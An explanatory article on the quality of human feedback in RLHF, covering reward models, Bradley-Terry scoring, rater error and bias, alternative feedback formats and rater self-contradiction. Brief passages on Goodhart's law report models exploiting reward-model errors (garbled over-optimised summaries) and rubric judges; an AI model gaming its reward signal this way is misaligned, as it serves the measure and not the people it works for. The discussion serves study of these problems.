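# The quality of human feedback used to train AI systems, and how feedback can reflect consequences

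## How human judgements become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI models on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers collect the judgements, train a second model to predict them, and adjust the first model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, and it remains one stage in the training of modern language models.

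A rater is anyone who judges an output for training or testing, whether a hired worker or an ordinary user. A rater may compare two outputs and say which is better, or rate one output on a scale. A thumbs up or down counts as a rating on a two-point scale.

Developers need these judgements because, after its first stage of training, a language model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), gives the example of a large model that had to complete a sentence about the US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida and a law on internet gambling. Nobody can write a formula that separates helpful answers from ones like this in every case, but people can usually recognise the better answer when they see both. RLHF turns their judgements into numbers, so it can teach a model only what those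 judgements contain. Careless raters add noise, raters without the relevant facts add errors, and raters who judge advice when it is given cannot know how it will turn out.

Take a renter who describes two flats to an assistant and asks which one to rent. The canal flat is cheap, freshly painted and close to a station. The hill flat costs more and looks tired, but it is dry. Four sources could judge the assistant's advice:

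- a hired rater who reads the transcript and knows only what the renter typed
- the renter on the same day, who has seen both flats
- the renter six months later, who has lived with the choice
- the record of repairs and of the deposit the renter lost, which contains nobody's opinion

The hired rater and the renter who judges on the day both give immediate feedback, meaning a judgement made at the end of the interaction. The renter's judgement after six months is hindsight feedback, and the record of repairs is an outcome signal. Standard RLHF uses immediate feedback, mostly from hired raters.

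### The steps of RLHF

The modern version of the method began with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed raters pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Raters typically answered in three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to score with a hand-written rule. OpenAI applied the approach to summaries of Reddit posts in 2020 and to general instructions in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the model produced by the 2022 project, InstructGPT, and the three-step training process that became standard.

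In the first step, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate those answers. As a result, the model tended to answer questions.

The second step was to collect the judgements. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a rater ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 comparisons, but these are not independent opinions. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons together as if they were separate data points, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they had to process all the comparisons from each prompt as a unit. The reward model was a language model with its last layer removed, so that it produced a number for a prompt and an answer instead of text. Training raised that number for answers that raters preferred and lowered it for those they ranked lower.

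No human judged anything in the third step. The model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changed the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. OpenAI subtracted a penalty from each score:

score = r − λ · log( probability of the answer now / probability of the answer before this step )

Here r is the reward model's score and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With λ at 0.1, an answer that has become about seven times as probable as it was loses 0.2 points. The penalty keeps the model's outputs close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned to predict judgements. Raters preferred the outputs of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size.

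*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced a method that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The method makes the same assumption about how raters choose as reward modelling does, so faulty comparisons harm its results too.

Some of what raters express never reaches the model by either route. Many interfaces let raters say how much better one answer is, and Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale for this. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that developers still reduced the result to a win or loss before training the reward model. One rater may find the advice about the hill flat slightly clearer, and another may think it will save the renter a thousand pounds, but both judgements become the same data point.

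### From comparisons to scores

A comparison is a choice, and a reward model has to produce a number. The bridge between them is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(uA − uB)))

The terms uA and uB stand for how good the two outputs are, and b for the rater's reliability. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other.

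Suppose answer A recommends the hill flat, with uA = 2, and answer B recommends the canal flat, with uB = 1, so A is better for the renter by one unit. A rater with b = 1 prefers A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. A more reliable rater with b = 3 prefers A 95% of the time. A rater with b = 0 picks each answer half the time, so the comparison carries no information about the flats.

Fitting a reward model uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. Suppose two groups of raters compare the same two answers, A and B. If 73 in 100 raters in the first group choose A, the best fit puts A's score above B's by log(73/27), or about 1. If 95 in 100 in the second group choose A, the gap is about 3. The standard training equations leave out b, so its effect is included in the scores, and the reward model can't distinguish careful raters who see a small difference from careless raters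 who see a large one.

The scores also have no zero point. Adding five to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices, as Rafailov and colleagues prove in general form. Comparisons therefore cannot show that an answer is good. If both answers overlook the damp in the canal flat, the rater still picks one, and training moves the model towards it.

The Bradley-Terry formula implies that a rater almost never errs when the difference between two outputs is big enough. Real raters do make such errors, so Christiano and colleagues, in early work, assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice, which caps the probability of a correct answer at 95%. Lambert raises a more basic objection in *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook. A single score per output makes sense only if preferences are consistent and stable, but people's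 preferences shift with context, change over time and mix many qualities together. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Practitioners still use the formula because a training algorithm can maximise a single number.

### True utility, the judgement and the prediction

In the worked case, we assumed that uA and uB were the real value of the advice to the renter, but RLHF cannot check that assumption. Most of the trouble with human feedback comes from mistaking one of three quantities for another.

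True utility is how good an output's effects are for the person it serves, whatever anyone says about it. For the renter, it includes the cost of the flat, the damp, the commute, the deposit and much that no record would capture. The human judgement is what a rater says when asked. The reward model's prediction is an estimate of what a rater would say. Of the three, the reinforcement learning step uses only this prediction.

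The judgement can differ from true utility because of random error, which varies from one judgement to the next and shrinks when developers average many of them, or because of shared bias, a mistake that many raters make in the same direction. The parameter b describes only random error. Suppose raters like confident, cheerful advice, and answer B has more of it, so they see B as one unit better than A when it is really one unit worse. A rater with b = 1 picks the better answer 27% of the time. If better concentration raises b to 3, that falls to 5%, because the raters choose the worse answer more consistently.

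OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes a mild case of this. Raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models came to write summaries as long as the set-up allowed. Raters preferred the larger model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. After a correction for length the figure was 65%, so length accounted for some of the improvement, but less than half.

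The raters for InstructGPT faced the same gap. Ouyang and colleagues point out that these raters had not written the prompts and so could misread what a user wanted. They also asked raters at first whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it called for "too much speculation" about how people would use the output. The question was meant to capture consequences, but the raters had no information about them. A hired rater who reads the renter's transcript is in much the same position.

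A reward model loses further information when it learns to predict human judgements. The InstructGPT reward models correctly predicted 72% of choices by raters whose data they were trained on, and 70% of choices by new raters. Some of this error is unavoidable, since the raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because a model can get better at predicting choices without becoming more useful for training.

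Training then favours outputs that benefit from the reward model's remaining errors. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. OpenAI tested this by training several summarisation models against the same reward model, with progressively weaker penalties for departing from the model they started from. As the models were optimised more heavily for the predicted score, quality as judged by raters rose at first and then fell. One heavily optimised summary of a post about taking up gymnastics at 28 began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". The reward model had not been trained on text like this, so its score for the summary was meaningless.

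That experiment used fresh human judgements as its standard, so it measured how far predictions were from human judgements. It could not have detected a gap between those judgements and true utility. If every rater preferred the cheerful advice about the canal flat, a fresh round of ratings would have made the training look successful.

### Human judgement beside other signals in 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. According to *PaperGym* (2026), the dominant method for reasoning tasks is reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, in which a program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs tests on code. No rater scores the output, although people still decide what to check. *RubricHub* (2026) states that this approach works only for tasks with a clear right answer. Advice on renting a flat, for example, has no clear right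 answer when the assistant gives it.

For open-ended tasks, many developers use an AI judge, a language model that gives comparisons or ratings in place of a person. The best-known early version is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which people write a list of principles, such as truthfulness, instead of judging outputs one at a time. A model then picks whichever of two outputs fits a principle better. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy with little bias, while AI data has little noise and more bias. AI judges therefore reduce random error at the risk of more shared bias, which averaging will not remove. The difference is only relative, though, since human raters also showed bias when judging long summaries. Lambert also reports that some of the better results come from having people label the hard cases and an AI judge label the rest.

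Written scoring rubrics make the AI judge's task more specific. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a rubric breaks quality into separate criteria, an AI judge assesses each one, and a formula combines the results into a single reward. One of Lambert's examples is a rubric for a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Its hard rules include exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and its softer principles include clear and engaging writing. Criteria this concrete are easier to inspect than one overall score, but a model in training can still learn to exploit whatever the judge fails to notice. A rubric for the renter's question might include comparing total monthly costs and mentioning the deposit, and an answer that recommends the damp flat could do both.

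Human comparisons can also shape the rubrics. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), researchers trained models to write rubrics for judging long research reports, then checked how often the rubrics favoured the report that people had preferred. They did so about 61% of the time when the models were trained with an AI judge's reward alone, and about 65% of the time with a reward based on human preferences. Adding the AI judge's reward to the human-preference reward barely changed the result.

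Training for the largest models also still uses direct human judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's hired workers. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data used during reinforcement learning and data generated by other AI models. It adds that chats may be used in training when users press the thumbs or feedback buttons. Neither document gives the proportions, and Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

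## How much a single judgement can teach a model

A judgement is informative to the extent that it should change a learner's estimate of true utility. The estimate should barely move if a rater says that the advice about the hill flat was polite, but it should move a lot if a surveyor who has inspected both flats says the advice was right. How far it should move depends on the errors raters make and on the form of the feedback. A choice between two answers, for example, can convey very little information.

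### Near ties and clear wins

In the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability p that a rater prefers answer A depends on the utility difference d = uA − uB and on the rater's reliability b. Statisticians use a quantity called Fisher information to measure how much one observation reveals about an unknown number. It is the square of the rate at which p changes with d, divided by the variance of the choice. Here p changes at the rate b·p(1 − p), and a choice between two options has variance p(1 − p), so

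information about d = [b·p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = b²·p(1 − p)

When a rater's reliability, b, is 1, a comparison of two equally good answers provides 0.25 units of information. This falls to 0.20 when the answers differ in quality by one unit, and to 0.045 when they differ by three. A learner therefore needs more than five times as many comparisons to measure a difference of three as precisely as a near tie. Large differences are harder to measure because almost every rater chooses the better answer, whether the difference is three or five. For near ties, information is proportional to the square of b, so a rater with b = 3 provides nine times as much as a rater with b = 1.

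By this measure, near ties are the best comparisons to collect. But the choice also matters least in a near tie. If one answer is better by 0.05 units, learning the wrong order leaves the renter only 0.05 units worse off. Raters are also least consistent on near ties. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the paper behind OpenAI's summarisation models, reports that its researchers agreed with one another about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons and about 65% on the hardest, which compared two outputs of the same model. The formula predicts some of that fall even if b stays constant. If b also drops on hard pairs, the advantage of near ties shrinks quickly. Halving b from 1 to 0.5 cuts the information in a tie to 0.06, about what a rater with b = 1 provides on an easy pair with a difference of 2.6.

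### What random error costs

Suppose that each rater picks the worse answer with probability e, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = (1 − e)² + e² = (1 + (1 − 2e)²) / 2

Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. At that rate, (1 − 2e)² is about 0.45, and e, the chance that a rater picks the worse answer, is about 0.16, or roughly one in six.

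If a vote for A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1, errors multiply the average vote by 1 − 2e, which is about two thirds for these raters, but leave the scatter of the votes about the same. Reaching a given precision therefore takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as it would without errors. That is 2.2 times as many for these raters, 4 times at an error rate of 25%, and 25 times at 40%, while at 50% no number of labels is enough.

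Developers can also ask three raters about each pair and take the majority label. This label is wrong only when at least two raters err, which happens with probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or about 0.07. But this triples the cost of labelling each pair. By the same rule, one majority label is worth 0.73 of an error-free label, while three single labels on different pairs are worth 1.36 in total. If new pairs are easy to generate, it is usually better to have each rater judge a different pair.

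The summarisation team spread its labels out, usually collecting one per comparison. Its attempts to filter the data mostly made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still better to include, and dropping the workers with the poorest agreement did not help. This fits the formula, in which any rater who errs less than half the time adds some information.

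*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses training pairs in which the preferred answer is the best of N candidates. When few human labels are available, it recommends a larger N, which takes more effort per pair but yields better comparisons. When an AI judge makes labels cheap, it recommends a smaller N and more pairs.

Experiments with deliberately damaged labels give a rough check on the formula. *DenseDPO* (2025) trained a video generator on preferences and got clearly better results with half the labels than with all of them when 40% were flipped. The formula predicts this result because it values the flipped set at 4% of a clean one, but any value below half would predict it too.

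The pattern of errors matters as well as their number. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), researchers drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, and 33.6% differed from the error-free label. Errors at that rate would require about nine times as many labels if they were spread evenly. But performance followed the same mathematical trend as with clean labels, with a slightly looser fit. Bradley-Terry errors fall mostly on near ties, where a wrong label does little harm. The researchers still suspect that the noise takes more samples to average out.

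Software can also use a small set of human labels to produce more. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) describes a small classifier that learns from 500 labels and the language model's internal activity, then labels other pairs. Training on its labels worked about as well as training on 1,000 to 2,500 of the original ones. This reduces the number of human labels needed, but the extra labels add no new opinions, and any bias in the first 500 can spread to the rest.

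### Why votes do not remove a shared bias

All of this arithmetic assumes that raters err independently. If they lean the same way, the expected squared error of an average of n judgements is

bias² + variance / n

Adding raters shrinks only the second term. In the earlier example of cheerful advice, each rater picks the better answer 27% of the time, so adding raters makes the majority more likely to pick the worse one. A majority of three picks the better answer 18% of the time, and a majority of 25 picks it less than 1% of the time.

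Agreement rates can't distinguish raters who make few errors from raters who make the same errors. InstructGPT's second group of raters, who had not taken the screening test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened group did. Either fewer errors or more shared errors could explain the difference.

The summarisation project offers a partial test of whether raters' errors are random, because its researchers judged some of the same pairs as its hired raters. Taking the majority of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the raters' errors were independent, agreement would have risen to about 78%, so their disagreements with the researchers were mostly random. The test would not detect a bias that both groups shared, such as a preference for long summaries.

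*CompOrca* (2026) provides a clearer case, with an AI judge that voted five times on whether each answer in a training dataset complied with the request. Unanimous votes matched human labels about 97% of the time. When one of the five votes was for non-compliance, the majority matched the human label only 44.7% of the time, and when two were, 39.5%. On these split votes, the minority was therefore right more often than the majority. If the judge's errors had been independent and each vote more often right than wrong, the majority would have been right more than half the time. Instead, the judge repeatedly missed the same failures.

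For the same reason, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls it "perilous" to test a model with the raters who trained it. Its authors agreed with each other on which of four options to choose about 60% of the time, but agreed with their hired raters only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. The hired raters may have been noisier, which calls for more labels, or they may have had a different idea of a good answer, which calls for other raters, better information or a record of what happened.

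### What other kinds of feedback convey

Comparisons are popular because they are quick and people find them easier than giving scores. Other kinds of feedback give the model different information, as the renter's case shows.

| Feedback | Example | What it conveys | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The hill-flat answer is better | The order of two answers | The size of the difference, and whether either answer is good |
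| Rating | 3 out of 10 | A level for one answer | The reason, and what a 3 means to this rater |
| Strength of preference | Much better | The order and a rough size | Whether raters mean the same by "much" |
| Written critique | It ignores the damp | A reason that applies to other answers | How much the fault matters, unless the rater adds it |
| Correction | A new version that warns of damp | The place of the fault and a better answer | How much better the new version is |

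A comparison conveys at most one bit, as *Feedback Descent* (2025) points out. A rater who errs 16% of the time conveys about 0.36 bits per comparison. Even a ranking of nine answers conveys at most 18.5 bits, because many of its 36 comparisons follow from the others. Text has no such limit, and in *LILO* (2025), a system that searches for the options a decision-maker likes best, one plain-language statement could be worth more than 8 to 16 comparisons. According to the paper, though, the effort behind a statement and the effort behind a comparison are hard to equate.

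CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, measured how long it takes human raters to give detailed feedback. The raters compared pairs of long answers, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, and ticked reasons. This took 455 seconds per pair, against 419 for the comparison alone. The difference was small because raters spent most of the time reading carefully. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each rewrite became a training pair with the new version marked as the better one.

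The model trained on these rewrites reached an Elo score of 1634 in human judgements, against 1465 for the model trained on the raters' comparisons. With that difference, the first model would win about 73% of head-to-head contests. Extra data does not explain the difference, since the rewriting method scored 1620 with the same number of pairs as the comparison method. The test was small, with 40 prompts and four judges, and the confidence interval for the difference only just excluded zero. Raters hardly ever marked the same passages, which CH-Wang and colleagues treat as variety rather than error, since nobody had asked the raters to mark every fault.

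Reasons also seem to make a reward model harder to exploit. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a small model to write short stories, with a stronger AI model acting as the human expert and giving each story a critique and a score. One reward model learned to reproduce the whole assessment and another only the score, from the same amount of data. With the score-only version, the stories began to get worse by the expert's standard within 200 training steps, even after each update of the reward model. The version trained on full assessments was much more reliable. Training with it achieved the same improvement as training directly on the expert's scores, with a third as many expert assessments, and about 80% of that improvement with a twentieth as many. A human expert would be less consistent than an AI model and would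 write less, so the reduction in assessments could be smaller with people.

Simulations with ideal raters show how much a model could learn from each format of feedback. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) generated six kinds of feedback from the true reward in ten simulated tasks, such as walking and driving. Descriptions, which in this study meant scores attached to groups of similar situations, generally worked best, though demonstrations did best in a swimming task.

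*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a complete set of comparisons narrows down the possible rewards further than a complete set of corrections or demonstrations does. This is because comparisons can rank any two courses of action, while a correction has to start from the same situation as the original. Raters of language models normally compare answers to the same prompt, so their comparisons lack this advantage.

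### How large a difference is

Because raters compare answers to one prompt at a time, their choices do not show how much one prompt matters relative to another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) uses this in a short proof. Suppose model 1 gives better medical answers and model 2 writes better poems. Two developers agree on every comparison, but one cares more about medicine and the other about poetry. Their data are identical, so any training method must pick the same model for both, and that model will be wrong for one of them.

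The usual reply is that the Bradley-Terry formula recovers the size of a difference from how often raters choose each answer. Whitfill and Slocum object that almost everyone will reject both an answer with an obvious spelling mistake and one with dangerous medical advice, so the frequencies are similar even though the stakes differ. Most datasets also contain only one judgement per pair, so there is no frequency to observe. A reward model can pool similar pairs, which helps with the lack of repeated judgements but doesn't separate minor errors from serious ones that raters reject equally often.

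Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show that the loss remains even with unlimited comparisons and no errors. Their example involves a model that cannot tell three requests apart and must use one strategy for all of them. With illustrative numbers, the utilities might be:

| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renter 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
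| Renter 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Renter 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

Strategy C is best overall, but A beats each of the others for two of the three renters. In this setting, RLHF amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each strategy a point for every rival it beats on each request. A gets four points, C three and B two, so training selects A and leaves the third renter with nothing.

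Strategies like C are safe choices that seldom come first. Zhao and colleagues suggest that careful reasoning is one of them. They gave an AI judge pairs of correct answers to maths and logic questions, and it usually chose the answer that included no checking of earlier steps, although checking helps on harder questions. They also prove that any training method that uses only comparisons will, for some goal, produce a model that falls short of the best available one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This is a worst case, and the proof does not show how often real training comes near it. In theory, a small number of judgements about how much better or worse an answer is, such as flags on especially bad answers, is enough to keep the shortfall within a constant factor.

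Whitfill and Slocum asked raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. They gathered over 25,000 amounts, and the raters reported spending roughly 6–10% longer on each item. In one test, two models differed on only three prompts, so raters could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of cases, against 83.3% for training on comparisons.

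In a full training run, the two methods matched raters' choices about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When each choice was weighted by the amount offered, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The model trained on amounts did worse on matters of style, because the amounts had shifted training towards answers that raters thought important. The amounts were hypothetical, though, and a rater who has not seen the canal flat can only guess how much a warning about damp is worth.

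Simple labels such as "slightly better" also help. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models on a seven-level scale and used training to determine how large a difference in score each level represents. On a standard benchmark, one such model made 282 errors, against 433 for a model that used only the direction of each preference. The average margin of the errors was also 87% smaller, but two reward models may score on different scales, so the number of errors is the safer measure. Older methods that set the size of each level by hand still did better in some of the tests.

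### How often an outcome occurs

Comparisons also give little information about how often each outcome occurs, which matters when developers use them to train a world model, a model that predicts what would follow from an action. Suppose that the canal flat's repair bill will be £0 with 80% probability and £1,000 with 20% probability. A truthful judge learns the actual bill and picks the closer of two predictions. A prediction of £500 beats £1,000 whenever the bill is £0, and it beats £0 whenever the bill is £1,000. If all pairs are equally common, the £500 prediction wins half of its comparisons, although it is never right. A model that fits the Bradley-Terry formula to these results gives £0 a probability of 66%, £500 25% and £1,000 9%.

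The same effect appears in a trained language model. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated robot arm pushing a cube past an object it should not touch. Each push could end in one of 12 ways. The researchers ran every situation with 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error, so they knew how often each outcome occurred. They first trained a small language model until its predictions were accurate, then kept training it on comparisons from a truthful judge that worked like the one in the repair example.

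Bradley-Terry training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that none of the 80 runs had produced. More comparisons did not reduce the shift, which was 33 points with 16 comparisons per situation and 38 to 43 points with 64 or more. Shi and colleagues had calculated before training that the method's ideal solution puts about 38 points on such outcomes, so extra data only brings the model closer to a wrong solution. When they trained the same starting model on the outcomes themselves, only 0.4 points ended up on outcomes that no run had produced.

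The comparisons did contain the missing information. When the training formula included the judge's exact rule for choosing a winner, a model trained on the same comparisons left about half a point on outcomes that never occurred. Developers who use human raters have no such rule, because nobody can write down exactly how a person chooses. The experiment also covers only one small model and one simulated task. In ordinary RLHF, developers use the scores to rank answers, not as probabilities of events, so this distortion arises only when the model has to forecast.

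The harm depended on which outcomes received the misplaced probability. Some of it went to accidents that were physically impossible in the simulation, which made safe pushes look dangerous. With a risk limit chosen before the comparison training, the model wrongly rejected about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%. When the researchers removed the impossible outcomes and repeated the training, about 29 points of the shift remained, but the average loss from bad decisions was small. Choosing a new risk limit also removed most of the loss in the original version, but this requires the true outcome frequencies, which the comparisons were meant to replace.

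## Why raters contradict themselves and each other

The Bradley-Terry formula describes a rater who has a view of both answers and sometimes picks the worse one, but some raters have no view. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave unrelated answers, as if many of them had picked at random. Survey researchers call an answer from someone with no opinion a non-attitude, and they think people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey changes the results a lot.

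People who do care about a question may still lack a settled answer. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often build a preference when asked for it, from whatever considerations come to mind. In gambling experiments, for instance, people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they turned down. People also choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" than when they read "10% mortality rate", which means the same thing.

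Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this research to RLHF. They divide ratings into four kinds:

- A non-attitude has no preference behind it. The rater answers because the task requires an answer.
- A constructed preference is one that the rater puts together on the spot. It shows which considerations the rater noticed that day, so it carries some information.
- A measurement artefact comes from a failure in the rating process, such as a rater who misunderstands the scale or skips the answer.
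- A genuine preference reflects what the rater values, although the rater may still be making up their mind.

Developers cannot tell from one rating whether it reflects a genuine preference, a constructed preference or a non-attitude, so every test requires a second rating. If a rater sees the same item weeks later and gives it a very different score, the first score was probably a non-attitude. A large shift when only the wording has changed suggests a constructed preference. Swapping the order of two answers reveals whether a rater picks whichever comes first. Developers can also check whether a rater takes a coherent position across different items that involve the same value, such as privacy. A genuine preference should pass these tests and also predict what the person does.

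Non-attitudes and constructed preferences are hard to tell apart in practice because both produce unstable scores. Ghafouri and colleagues separate them by content, calling a rating a non-attitude if they can think of no reason why anyone would prefer a higher or lower score.

These kinds of ratings also harm training in different ways. Ratings picked at random add only random error, but constructed preferences can add shared bias, because a striking word may affect many raters in the same way. Raters without an opinion can also add shared bias if they tend to choose the longer answer or the one on the left.

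### How often people contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people talked with language models and scored the replies out of 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful it would be to answer certain requests. The researchers used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They counted a difference of 15 points or more as a conflict, and found conflicts in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

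The clearest cases come from PRISM, where some raters scored the same reply to the same prompt from the same model more than once. In 44 such cases, the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. One person scored a standard reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases, including this one, as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of the 14, a rater gave 87 and then 54 to a reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply was neutral, which could seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases were measurement artefacts, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the prompt, which the same rater scored 1 on another occasion. The last case was a genuine but unsettled preference.

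These shares depend heavily on the researchers' view of the content. They classed all 18 conflicts over greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they saw no plausible basis for a preference. But the raters may have had a reason, because PRISM's scores come from whole conversations, and a reply that suits the start of one conversation could be out of place in the middle of another.

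The 19.9% figure is weaker evidence. Almost all of the 136 conflicting pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had the same reply. In the rest, the rater gave different scores to different replies, as raters are supposed to do. An appendix to the paper gives a rate of 54.9% at the same similarity threshold, from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, and does not explain the difference.

PluriHarms never showed a rater the same request twice, so it measured raters' consistency using seven pairs of similar requests. The researchers considered three of these pairs equivalent in all but wording. On those three, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. In the most extreme case, a rater scored one request for instructions to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and the other at 0.

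Comparing the average scores shows whether collecting more ratings would help. Two requests about finding security flaws in an app averaged 48 and 49, although 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. These differences went in both directions, so averaging removes the effect. The two reactor requests averaged 80 and 65. The wording shifted raters' scores in the same direction, so adding raters would not correct it. However, the two reactor requests may not be quite equivalent. One asks how to speed up the reaction while ignoring alarms, and the other asks how to maximise power output, which sounds more like an engineering problem.

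The other four pairs differ in substance. In one pair, both requests ask for a story about children who torment a cat, but only one asks for the injuries. A rater who gives that request a much higher score is being consistent. The researchers agree in their detailed analysis of these pairs, but they still count the difference as a conflict in the 35.7% figure. Their breakdown implies that about 106 of the 240 conflicts are of this sort. The three equivalent pairs give a fairer figure, since only the wording differs, and about 29% of their scores differed by more than 15 points. In a small follow-up survey of 15 people, about 13% shifted by at least 15 points when only the wording changed.

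### What happens when developers remove inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent raters affect the overall verdict on what is harmful. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy and self-harm. For each rater, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance expected from a random set of that rater's scores. Raters with a ratio below the median, the more consistent half, gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the others. The researchers then drew panels of five raters and took a majority vote on each request. Leaving out raters with high ratios flipped the verdict for 18.6% of requests. They conclude that inconsistency makes judgements more permissive, so it would add bias as well as noise. Age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, so developers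 could not screen for it in advance.

But this ratio measures how much raters' scores vary across different requests on one theme, not whether raters contradict themselves. Suppose five privacy requests range from finding a company's address to stalking a neighbour. One rater scores them 90, 95, 95, 100 and 100, with a variance of 14. Another scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, with a variance of 800. If both raters have a usual variance of 900, their ratios are about 0.02 and 0.89. The filter would remove the second rater, who may just see more difference between mild and serious requests.

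Scores near the top of the scale also have little room to vary, so low ratios would tend to go with high harm scores even if nobody contradicted themselves. Dividing by each rater's usual variance corrects for people who score everything high, but not for people who score everything in one theme high.

The effect on the average is also smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves of the raters, so removing one half moves the overall average by about 6.5 points. An appendix lists 17 requests whose verdict flips when only low-ratio raters vote and 11 when only high-ratio raters vote, but it does not show how these produce 18.6%. The researchers did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they call the effect on training an open question.

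Of the objections they answer, they take most seriously the claim that better noise models could handle inconsistency, for example by estimating each rater's reliability separately. They reply that such models cannot tell a meaningless answer (a non-attitude) from one that depends on wording (a constructed preference). Developers should discard a non-attitude, but they should improve the question that led to a constructed preference.

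Another objection is that the raters were inattentive. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that contradictions persist among people who pass attention checks, but they give no separate figures for that group, and inattention would explain quite well why a greeting received three different scores. They answer critics who expect errors to average out by arguing that some errors are systematic. They accept that ratings may become less important as automatically checked rewards are used, but say that safety training, personalisation and evaluation still rely on human judgement. They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are in practice or how much they affect finished models.

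Checking whether raters contradict themselves need not cost much. In a project that buys 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving each rater 15 to 20 repeated items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They also suggest an "unsure" button, which would let people without an opinion say so.

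### When raters disagree with one another

Raters who are each consistent can still disagree with each other. Suppose two raters judge the advice to rent the hill flat, and only one approves of it. One may have misread the rent, or they may understand "helpful" differently. They may disagree about whether a dry flat is worth the extra money, which is a difference in values. Or one may know something the other doesn't.

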